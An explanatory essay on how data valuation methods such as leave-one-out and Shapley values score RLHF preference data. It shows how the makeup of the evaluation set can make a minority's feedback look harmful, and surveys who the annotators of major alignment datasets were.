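# Whose loss counts when valuing preference data from diverse populations

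## How a person's feedback is given a value

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's judgments. A person reads a prompt and two possible responses and picks the better one. Developers then use a large collection of these picks to steer the assistant toward answers that people like. The records of these comparisons are called preference data, and the people who make the comparisons are called annotators. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

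Preference data is expensive and uneven in quality, so developers want to know which parts of it are worth having. Data valuation methods score training examples, or the people who contributed them, by how much they improve a model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, list proposed uses for these scores, including deciding what to pay contributors and which examples to discard.

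Developers usually measure improvement by the model's error on a set of people's judgments kept out of training. An annotator who shares those people's taste will look useful, while an equally careful annotator with different taste may seem to make the model worse. In a diverse population, the value given to someone's feedback therefore depends on a decision about whose judgments the error is measured against.

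### From a judgment to a loss

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) represents a preference record as four items: the prompt, the two responses, and a label of 0 or 1 showing which response the annotator chose. A reward model learns from many such records to give any response a numerical score, higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. It is typically a language model with an extra final layer that outputs the score.

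The bridge from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that a judge picks item A over item B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual rewriting. If each strength equals e to the power r, where r is the item's score, then only the gap between the scores matters:

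P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 2.2 gives 90% and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%. No finite lead gives 100%.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce the log loss. For one record, the log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose.

| Model's probability for A | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B |
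|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 |

Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Moving the predicted probability of A from 90% to 99% reduces the loss by 0.095 for each person who chooses A and increases it by 2.303 for each person who chooses B.

A reward model scores responses, and a separate language model, the policy, produces them. Developers tune the policy to score well under the reward model, or they skip the reward model and tune the policy directly on preference data. The best-known method of the second kind, direct preference optimization, keeps the same log loss. Its score for a response depends on how much more likely the policy makes that response than a reference model does (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*). Arguments about the log loss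 therefore apply with or without a reward model.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score that applies to all annotators. Standard practice, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), is to pool the judgments and fit one reward model to them, so two annotators who disagree are treated as two noisy readings of the same quantity. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the best single prediction for any pair of responses is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. If 900 comparisons come from people who always choose A and 100 from people who always choose B, the reward model predicts a 90% preference for A, which nobody in the sample holds.

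In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object to reducing disagreement to the majority signal in this way. They propose using several reward functions, built so that the share of functions favoring A matches the share of annotators who do. *Hidden Consensus* cites a view from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. On this view, how a developer aggregates preferences is a normative choice and cannot be a neutral technical step.

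### Leaving data out

Leave-one-out is the simplest way to value a piece of data. Train a model with it, train another without it, and compare. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, state it as a difference in performance. In terms of loss it reads:

value of i = (loss of the model without i) − (loss of the model with i)

A positive value means i made the model better, where i can be one record, all records from one annotator, or all records from a group of annotators.

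Valuing every record this way takes one training run per record plus one for the full dataset, as Zhang and colleagues point out, which is infeasible for a large language model. Influence functions estimate the same difference without retraining. Shapley values average a contributor's marginal improvement over all the orders in which contributors could be added. Calculating them exactly takes even more computation than retraining once per record.

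The value given to a person's feedback depends partly on things that have little to do with that person. Ghorbani and Zou note that it depends on the learning algorithm, the rest of the training data and the performance measure. Zhang and colleagues found that a preference pair that helps one language model may harm another. Many valuation methods also depend on how well a model would perform after training on almost no data, and Diehl and Wilson show that different reasonable answers to that question can change the results a great deal. Leave-one-out avoids this problem because it only compares the full dataset with the dataset minus one item.

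The value given to a person's feedback still depends on the test set. Diehl and Wilson regard this dependence as intrinsic to the task, which seems right, but it means that developers must choose the test set well whatever formula they use. Min and colleagues treat the dependence as a tool. If the concise response always wins in the validation set, training records in which an annotator rewarded length alone will show up as harmful, and the developer can find them. The same would happen if those annotators sincerely wanted longer answers.

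### The weighted sum

The evaluation distribution is the mix of people, prompts and response pairs on which the developer measures a model's loss. Divide the people into groups, and let the group weight w_g be the share of the evaluation distribution that group g makes up. The weights add up to one. If L_g is the model's average loss on group g, the average loss over everyone is

L = Σ w_g L_g

Now put this into the leave-one-out formula. The evaluation set stays the same while the training data changes, so the weights are identical in both terms and the subtraction goes through group by group:

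value of i = Σ w_g × (L_g without i − L_g with i) = Σ w_g × (value of i to group g)

A contributor's value is a weighted average of their value to each group, and whoever designs the evaluation chooses the weights. Different weights can change the value even when the contributor, the feedback and the model stay the same.

This result holds for any value that is linear in the loss, not only leave-one-out. Ghorbani and Zou make linearity one of their conditions for an equitable valuation, because test loss is normally a sum over test points, and so a training example's value should be the sum of its values for predicting each of those points. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, note that linearity holds for the whole family of methods that includes leave-one-out and Shapley values, and they use it to represent valuation geometrically.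 Each training example is a point, with one coordinate for its value under each criterion. A choice of weights is a direction, and the examples are ranked by how far they lie in that direction.

Their criteria are things like helpfulness and harmlessness, but groups of people can serve as criteria equally well. Suppose that Ana's feedback lowers the loss of group 1 by 0.10 and of group 2 by 0.02, while Ben's lowers them by 0.04 and 0.20. Ana ranks higher if group 2 makes up less than a quarter of the evaluation set, and Ben ranks higher if it makes up more. If each person's feedback helped both groups equally, reweighting the groups could not change the order, so the composition of the evaluation set matters only to the extent that the groups gain differently from the same data.

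The value given to an example can change with the measure of performance. Tamine and colleagues ranked the same training examples under accuracy and under F1 score, two ordinary measures of how well a classifier works. With Shapley values, the rank correlation ranged from 0.95 on one public dataset to −0.47 on another, a credit dataset, where examples that ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other. Diehl and Wilson studied a common data-cleaning rule that drops the lowest-valued tenth of examples. For 2% to 5% of the examples, whether they were dropped depended on choices about the measure that Diehl and Wilson consider equally defensible.

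Results on preference data have been more consistent. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, valued nine sources of preference data under three reward models. Sources with a large positive value under one reward model tended to keep a positive value under the others. This suggests that some data is useful under several different measures. It is weaker evidence about diverse people, because the study compared reward models rather than populations, and one of the reward models comes from the same project as the preference data.

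Linearity also makes values easy to manipulate. Diehl and Wilson prove that a valuator who can pick from a small set of defensible measures can find the one that most favors a chosen set of contributors, with modest extra effort. The search is trivial when the valuator is choosing group weights, because anyone who has computed each contributor's value to each group can get the result for any weighting by arithmetic. An honest valuator can use the same arithmetic to report how the ranking of contributors changes across plausible weights, without training another model.

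Worst-group loss, by contrast, is the average loss of whichever group the model predicts worst. It is a maximum, so it does not split into a sum over groups. Suppose some data lowers group 1's loss from 1.0 to 0.5 and leaves group 2's loss unchanged. If group 2's loss is 0.3, the worst-group loss falls by 0.5. If group 2's loss is 0.8, the worst-group loss falls by only 0.2, because group 2 is now the worst-predicted group. The data is worth the same to each group in both cases, so no fixed weights can turn those two values into the worst-group value, which also depends on each group's starting loss. Minimax training tunes a model to keep the worst-group loss low.

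*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes benchmarks that model each member of a "jury" separately and combine the members' ratings through a welfare function with an adjustable parameter, α. The function is a plain average at α = 0, and as α goes to infinity, only the lowest rating counts. Settings in between give extra weight to the people the system serves badly. The simple split into group values no longer holds at any α above 0.

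### Two groups who want opposite things

Suppose a majority always prefers response A, a minority always prefers response B, and the reward model has no information about who is judging. After training on the majority's data alone, the model gives A a probability of 99%. The developer then adds the minority's data, which makes up 10% of the new total, and the probability drops to 90%.

Adding the minority's data raises the majority's loss from 0.010 to 0.105 and lowers the minority's loss from 4.605 to 2.303, so the data is worth −0.095 to the majority and +2.303 to the minority. Its overall value depends on how much weight each group's loss gets.

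| Minority's share of the evaluation | Majority's part | Minority's part | Value of the minority's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.093 | +0.046 | −0.047 |
| 4% | −0.091 | +0.092 | +0.001 |
| 10% | −0.086 | +0.230 | +0.144 |
| 50% | −0.048 | +1.151 | +1.10 |

The break-even point is a minority share of just under 4% of the evaluation. Below that, leave-one-out marks the minority's data as harmful, and a developer who filters out harmful data would delete all of it.

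The sign changes because average log loss is lowest when a model's predictions match the proportions in the evaluation set. If a share w of the evaluation set prefers B, the best prediction is a probability of 1 − w for A. At a share of 2% the ideal is 98%, and the model without the minority's data, at 99%, is closer to it than the model with the data, at 90%. At a share of 10% the ideal is exactly 90%, which matches the model with the data. The minority's judgments are equally sincere and consistent in every row of the table. They get a negative value at 2% because the minority makes up a larger share of the training data than of the evaluation set. If the minority had supplied 2% of the training data instead of 10%, the value of its judgments in the same evaluation would be slightly positive, about +0.004.

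By worst-group loss the minority's data is worth 2.30, whatever the weights, since the minority is the worst-predicted group both before and after.

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher. The model scores A higher at both 90% and 99%, so in both cases it gets every majority judgment right and every minority judgment wrong. Measured by accuracy, the minority's data is therefore worth exactly zero, both for the average and for the worst group.

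Accuracy may be closer to what users experience than its crudeness suggests. A policy that always returns the higher-scoring response returns A with or without the minority's data. Developers usually tune the policy with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under that objective multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With even starting odds and β = 1, the minority's data lowers the odds from 99:1 to 9:1, and a minority user would at least sometimes see B. With β = 0.1, the odds are still about 3.5 billion to 1 even with the minority's data.

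Sorensen and colleagues found similar evidence in real models when they compared language models' answers to opinion questions with those of survey respondents. Nearly all of the models were further from the human distribution after alignment training than before it. The distance between Google's Gemma 7B and respondents in the United States rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where zero means identical distributions. A group's data can lower a model's log loss on that group without changing the answers its members get.

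Valuing annotators one at a time can also understate what a minority's feedback is worth. Suppose the minority consists of 100 annotators who each supply one of 1,000 comparisons, and also makes up 10% of the evaluation. Removing one of them moves the prediction from 90% to 90.1% and raises the average loss by about 0.000005, so the 100 individual values add up to less than 0.001. Removing all 100 moves the prediction to 99% and raises the average loss by 0.144. Removing a single annotator has little effect because the other 99 express the same preference. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found, more generally, that adding up individual values mismeasures a group's effect. To measure what a group's feedback is worth, a developer has to remove the whole group at once.

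### When the model receives the group as an input

The two groups conflicted because the model had to make the same prediction for both. A model that is also given the person's group, or some other cue to what the person wants, can predict A for the majority and B for the minority, so neither group's data needs to hurt predictions for the other.

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make AI systems serve people whose preferences and values differ. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three senses of pluralism in AI models. A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully reflect a given perspective on request. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, presents all the reasonable answers, so if A and B were both reasonable, it would offer both. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would,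 so if a tenth of the population preferred B, it would return B a tenth of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues concede that the distributional sense needs a target population but leave open who that should be for a general-purpose assistant. Choosing that population is again the problem of how to weight groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts more recent methods by the same three senses. It places personalized reward models, which learn a separate scoring rule for a user or group, under steerability.

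Steering removes the conflict, but data that greatly improves predictions for a small group can still have little effect on the average loss. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of the evaluation. A model that has learned nothing about this minority gives each response in a pair a 50% probability, for a loss of 0.693 on the minority's comparisons. Training on the minority's data raises the probability of the response it prefers to 90% and lowers that loss to 0.105, while predictions for the majority stay the same. The average loss falls by 0.02 × 0.588, or about 0.012.

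Sampling noise can easily hide a change of that size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an average score as the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number. For 1,000 comparisons with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.016, which is more than the improvement. If the developer tests the two models on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.022.

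Miller recommends testing both models on the same items and analyzing the differences item by item. This removes the variation the models share, since items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In the example, about 980 of the 1,000 differences are exactly zero and about 20 are 0.588. The standard error falls to roughly 0.003, which makes an improvement of 0.012 easy to detect.

In practice, retraining a model will shift the majority's predictions a little even if nothing relevant has changed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, counts this random variation as part of "prediction noise", which averaging over repeated predictions can reduce. On a coding test with 164 questions, averaging and pairing two typical models' results by question reduced the smallest detectable difference between them from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

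Pairing makes a small effect easier to detect, but not larger. At a weight of 2%, a fall of 0.588 in the minority's loss changes the average as much as a fall of 0.012 in everyone else's, so a developer who ranks data sources by average loss would have no reason to prefer a source that produces the first over one that produces the second. The minority's own loss is far more informative. With the same standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of twenty comparisons has a standard error of about 0.11, so a fall of 0.588 is easy to detect even in a sample that small. But the developer needs a record of which twenty comparisons came from the minority to calculate that loss.

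## Who supplied the feedback in alignment datasets

Some well-known preference datasets do not record who made each judgment. In a comparison of public datasets in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data does not link judgments to individual annotators, so nobody can use it to calculate the loss on women, or on people over 50, even if the annotators included many of both.

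A balanced panel of annotators can still produce unbalanced data. A few annotators may supply most of the judgments, or the responses they compare may be so similar that people with different values have nothing to disagree about. Researchers have published evidence on all of these problems, but very little of it concerns the feedback used to train current commercial models.

### Who the annotators were

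OpenAI hired 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI to provide feedback for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a voluntary survey of these contractors, which 19 answered. Ten of the 19 described themselves as Southeast Asian and six as White. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who gave a nationality, and Americans 17%. Seventeen of the 19 had a university degree. In a sample this small, one person accounts for more than five percentage points, and the 21 contractors who did not reply may have been quite different.

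OpenAI selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Candidates ranked model responses and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own labels. Such a test screens out careless workers, but it can also exclude careful ones whose preferences differ from the researchers'.

For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers use common sense to decide what counted as helpful or harmless. For a related project, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to provoke harmful answers. Among survey respondents, 79% were White, close to the census figure of 75.8%, but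 66% had at least a college degree, twice the national share of 32.9%.

Two other developers reported similar imbalances. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) surveyed 21 annotators and found that they were more likely to be White and American. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledged that its crowdworkers included too many people aged 25 to 34 and might not reflect its users.

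Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought feedback from a much wider range of people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 participants in 75 countries, who described in their own words how an AI should behave and then rated responses in live conversations with language models. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for research studies. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers matched samples of 300 people to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample is less balanced. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes it as highly educated and reports that more than 65% of participants are White and more than 40% live in those two countries.

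Meta's Community Alignment dataset (Zhang, Milli and colleagues) contains feedback from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity across all five countries.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people on Prolific, 51% of them in the United States and 48% in Germany. About 68% were White, 13% Black, 6% Asian and 3% Hispanic. Including people who leaned either way, 54% were liberal and 19% were conservative. The researchers give no figures for education.

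The table compares sex and age where researchers have published them. The Anthropic figures, which Kirk and colleagues compiled, cover only the people who gave more than 80% of the feedback.

| Dataset | People described | Women | Younger annotators | Older annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 of 40 | 42% | 74% under 35 | 5% aged 55–64, none older |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 28 | 46% | 46% under 35 | None over 54 |
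| PRISM | 1,500 | 48% | 50% under 35 | 13% aged 55–64, at most 7% older |
| US–German study | 1,095 | 50% | 44% aged 18–30 | 4% over 60 |

The share of women is close to half in most of these datasets, but older people are scarce in all of them.

PLURAL derives its preference data from existing survey answers instead of recruiting annotators. Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, in which trained interviewers questioned nationally representative samples in 92 countries and territories. They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, including China, Brazil, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe and Iceland, and matched each sample to the country's population by sex, age and education. A language model then turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response the person would supposedly prefer and one they would supposedly reject. This produced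 about 500,000 preference records.

This gives PLURAL better national coverage than any other dataset, but the 2,000 respondents never saw the responses attributed to them. A record may reflect the language model's prediction of what, say, an elderly Japanese man who values family would want to hear. The researchers checked by hand that the records were faithful to the survey and found occasional culturally irrelevant details.

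### What developers disclose

OpenAI has published much less about its annotators since InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' alignment documents, lists the InstructGPT demographics but reports no further information for GPT-4 and later work. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, still found little transparency about how model providers carry out alignment. Meta's researchers described the Community Alignment annotators in detail, but those annotators contributed to an open research dataset, so the description does not document the feedback behind a particular commercial assistant.

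Developers may be secretive partly for privacy reasons, since some feedback comes from users. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this concern in 2022 but argued that companies should separate alignment data from commercial data and share the alignment data openly. They suggested that an independent organization could create such data and involve a wider set of people in its decisions.

Some feedback now comes from language models instead of annotators. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares responses against a written list of principles, so annotator demographics matter less and it matters more who wrote the principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one effort to involve the public in writing such principles, and it included only US citizens.

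### How many judgments each person gives

A group's weight in a dataset depends on how many members it has and how many judgments each one supplies. If a panel has equal numbers of men and women but each man judges four times as many pairs as each woman, men supply 80% of the judgments, even though a table of annotator demographics would show an even split.

Contributions to the early datasets were very uneven. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of their roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. In the helpful-and-harmless data, 28 people gave more than 80% of the feedback. If that share also holds for the 169,352 comparisons in the public release, those 28 people supplied an average of at least 4,800 each. At that average, a preference shared by seven of them would have influenced the data at least as much as one shared by all the annotators outside the 28.

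The table gives the counts that Zhang, Milli and colleagues report for three public datasets.

| | Helpful-and-harmless | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

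Annotators made about 18 comparisons each on average in PRISM and about 65 in Community Alignment. Each average is close to its dataset's median, which suggests that no small group dominates either dataset. Community Alignment's annotators also overlap in the prompts they judged. This is useful for studying groups, because when only one person judges each prompt, researchers cannot easily tell whether two people disagree or answered different questions.

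Prompts can be concentrated among a few people too. InstructGPT's reward model learned mostly from prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Ouyang and colleagues report that the average customer supplied about 5 prompts to the training set and 28 to the validation set. Dividing the number of customer prompts in each set by these averages gives about 5,000 customers for training and only about 500 for validation.

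### What people have to choose between

Preference data can only capture differences between people's preferences that the prompts and responses bring out. About 96% of InstructGPT's prompts, and probably more, were in English. A dataset of English requests for writing help can contain little evidence about how people in different countries want an assistant to discuss religion, whoever the annotators are.

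Even with a suitable prompt, annotators' choices may not show how their preferences differ if the responses are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Developers usually get the candidate responses by sampling several times from a language model. If every sample is secular, an annotator who wanted a religious reply has to choose on other grounds, perhaps length or tone, and the data don't record that preference.

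To find out how common this is, the researchers compared people with language models on 60 everyday prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five Community Alignment countries. Each participant chose among four responses to each of 20 prompts. Most of the response sets contrasted either traditional with secular values, or economic and physical security with self-expression. Political scientists have found that these two contrasts account for much of the variation in values around the world.

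People in every country differed widely on both contrasts. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used another model to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of participants' scores fell within the range the models covered. The gap may be somewhat smaller in practice, because the main analysis excluded cases where participants chose an unedited response from Meta's Llama model over the three responses written to express particular values.

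Sampling several responses from the same model did not help much. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained a response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one emphasizing security. In the other sets, people who favor those values could not choose a response that expressed them.

As a remedy, the researchers propose generating the four responses together, so that including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. In practice, they asked one model to write "four responses that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded response rose from 30% to 53%. A person with traditional values could therefore express that preference in about 600 of 1,000 sets, instead of 150.

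The researchers also tested whether the change made preferences easier to learn. They took prompts from PRISM and had a language model play an annotator who always chose the response closest to one specified value. They trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the trained model's answers fitted that value better than the original model's. With ordinary sampling, the trained models won little more than the half expected by chance, even when the candidate responses came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated sampling from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.

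The simulated annotators were perfectly consistent and all had the same preferences, so neither noise nor a majority outvoting a minority could have caused the failure under ordinary sampling. The same language model chose the preferred responses and judged the results, which makes the test a fair comparison of sampling methods but weaker evidence of how satisfied real people would be.

A group's feedback can look worthless in data valuation because of the responses its members saw. If the candidate responses express nearly identical values, adding annotators with traditional values teaches the model almost nothing about those values. Increasing the group's weight cannot fix this, because the improvement being weighted is close to zero.

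### How far preferences differ by group

Recruiting by age, sex or ethnicity changes the data only if those characteristics predict what people prefer. To test this, Ali and colleagues had each participant rate the toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness of five responses to gender-related prompts. They then estimated the effect of each demographic characteristic while holding the others constant.

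Men had 18% lower odds than comparable women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If half of women rated a response as toxic, about 45% of men would. Black participants had 58% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher sensitivity rating, so a rate of 50% among White participants would correspond to about 61% among Black participants. Conservatives rated responses as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did.

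The researchers estimated 70 demographic effects across the five scales, and only seven were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four. Four of the seven had p-values of 0.001 or less, so those four are unlikely to be flukes. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any scale. But the study had only 46 participants over 60 and 28 Hispanic participants, so it could easily have missed real differences involving those groups.

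People within a group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.38 for toxicity judgments among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. Most of a person's judgments are therefore hard to predict from their group.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a person came from, using the person's answers to dozens of questions about values. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Small differences between countries on each question can add up to a reliable prediction of a person's country, even if country is a poor predictor of the person's answer to any one question.

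Broad agreement can also hide differences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read what all 1,500 PRISM participants wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of participants mentioned any other value. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as providing sources, giving expert opinion, or offering unpopular views. The answers were short and reflected what came to mind first, so people who left out a value may still care about it.

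These results suggest that demographic balance is a rather imprecise way to represent differences in values. Replacing some men with women might change the estimated value of a piece of feedback only slightly, because both groups would gain similar amounts from it. The estimate could change much more if people who dislike religious consolation replaced people who want it, but censuses don't classify people this way.

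### From a skewed pool to a skewed model

A model trained by young, educated annotators may take on the values of young, educated people. The most direct evidence for this comes from Ali and colleagues, who fine-tuned seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on the researchers' toxicity scale than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

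The last two results may seem odd, since conservative and Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness. One possible explanation for them is that feedback from people who are already satisfied with a response changes the model less during training. The scores also came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and its scoring of emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'.

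All three effects are fairly small. Keeping every rating instead of reducing disagreements to a majority vote lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between men's and women's feedback.

Opinion surveys provide similar but less direct evidence. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from public opinion polls, and compared language models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, and people aged 65 and over were among those whose opinions the models reflected poorly. The finding about older people is consistent with the shortage of older annotators in the early datasets but does not establish that the shortage was the cause, because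 the text models learn from before receiving feedback may also underrepresent older people.

InstructGPT's annotators are a reason to doubt that models simply absorb their annotators' values. Slightly more than half of those surveyed described themselves as Southeast Asian, and fewer than a fifth were American. If models did simply absorb these values, the pool should have pulled InstructGPT toward the values of Filipinos and Bangladeshis. Yet critics of language models, including Agarwal and colleagues, usually complain that the models reflect Western values. OpenAI chose annotators who agreed with its researchers, which may explain part of this. The annotators also followed detailed instructions, so the judgments they recorded may differ from their own preferences. For the final evaluations, those instructions prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness over helpfulness in most cases.

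The original language model also affects the outcome of feedback training. Bai and colleagues found that gender bias in their models after this training was very strongly correlated with bias in the underlying models. Feedback that expresses different values may not fully overcome that starting point. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models on PLURAL records from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each model moved closer to its country's cultural profile, with errors falling by 16% to 28%. But the models differed much less than the countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between countries. A different training method preserved 30%, so the data contained more information about national differences than the first method used.

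There is also some evidence that large models can learn from a small share of the data. Anthropic had more comparisons about helpfulness than about harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues tried giving the harmlessness comparisons more weight in training. Increasing that weight tenfold raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in a very small model but by only 1.5% in their largest. But the two kinds of comparison usually involve different prompts, so a large model can learn a separate rule for each. It cannot do this when two groups give opposite answers to the same prompt and nothing in the input identifies the group.

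On balance, the makeup of the annotator pool affects the model, but a table of demographics is a poor predictor of how much. The effect also depends on the instructions, the responses annotators are shown, the training method and the model's starting point.

### Held-out data from the same pool

Developers commonly set aside a random part of their preference data for evaluation, so the evaluation set has roughly the same mix of people, prompts and responses as the training set. If older people supply 4% of the judgments in the full dataset, they will supply about 4% of those in the evaluation set. A larger evaluation set reduces random error but does not correct this imbalance.

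Suppose 10% of the annotators prefer response B and the rest prefer A, while 40% of the model's users prefer B. The table shows the average log loss of two models, one that learned the annotators' proportions and one that learned the users'.

| Model's probability for A | Loss on held-out annotators | Loss on users |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.984 |
| 60% | 0.551 | 0.673 |

The model that serves users worse scores better on the held-out set. If the developer collected more feedback from people who prefer B, and the prediction moved from 90% to 60%, the new data would have a value of −0.226 on the old held-out set and +0.311 among users. A developer who relied on the held-out set would discard the feedback that the original pool lacked.

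Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts in both the training and validation data for InstructGPT's reward model, and OpenAI's contractors wrote the rest. Ouyang and colleagues also used reward-model scores to choose among versions of the language models they had trained on written demonstrations, because those scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. Those preferences also came from OpenAI's contractors, so the contractors' taste could influence which models OpenAI kept as well as what the models learned.

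Uneven contributions make the problem worse. If 28 people supply most of the comparisons and the developer splits the data at random into training and test sets, the same 28 people dominate both. The model can then score well by learning their individual habits. Keeping all of each annotator's judgments in one set prevents this and gives a better estimate of how the model would do with new annotators from the same pool. It still doesn't show how the model would do with people the developer would never have recruited.

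Candidate responses are also as similar to one another in held-out sets as in training sets. If only 15% of training sets contain a response with traditional values, about 15% of held-out sets will too. A model could ignore traditional values almost completely and lose very little accuracy.

A developer who knows who made each judgment can correct part of the imbalance by reweighting, as pollsters do with survey responses and some chatbot rankings now do with votes. But reweighting can make the results less precise. In the US–German study, 4.2% of participants were over 60. To represent a population in which a quarter of adults are over 60, each of those 46 people would have to count for about six. The whole sample of 1,095 would then be only about as precise as an unweighted sample of 530, and the results for older people would still depend on 46 individuals. Reweighting cannot represent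 a group with no members in the pool, such as people over 54 among the main contributors to Anthropic's data.

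## Valuing patients and faces with Data Shapley

The Shapley value, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is a rule for dividing credit among people who produce something together. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied it to training data in *Data Shapley*. In that paper and an earlier version, *What is your data worth?*, they valued data from hospital patients and whole health centers, as well as photographs of faces. They valued the photographs on a test set with a very different mix of people from the training data, and images of an underrepresented group received the highest values. In a hospital experiment without this correction to the test set, racial minorities' data received lower values.

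### How the method divides credit

Ghorbani and Zou set three conditions for an equitable valuation. Data that never changes the model's performance, whatever other data it is combined with, has zero value. Two people whose data would improve every possible dataset by the same amount get the same value. Values must also be linear, which lets a contributor's value be split into a weighted sum over groups.

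Leave-one-out also meets these three conditions. Unlike leave-one-out, the Shapley value meets a fourth, efficiency, which *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) lists with the others. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the whole gain from training on all the data.

Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on the data of a set of contributors S. With n contributors, the Shapley value is

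value of i = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other contributors, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Dividing by it gives every size equal weight. The result equals the average improvement i brings over all orders of arrival.

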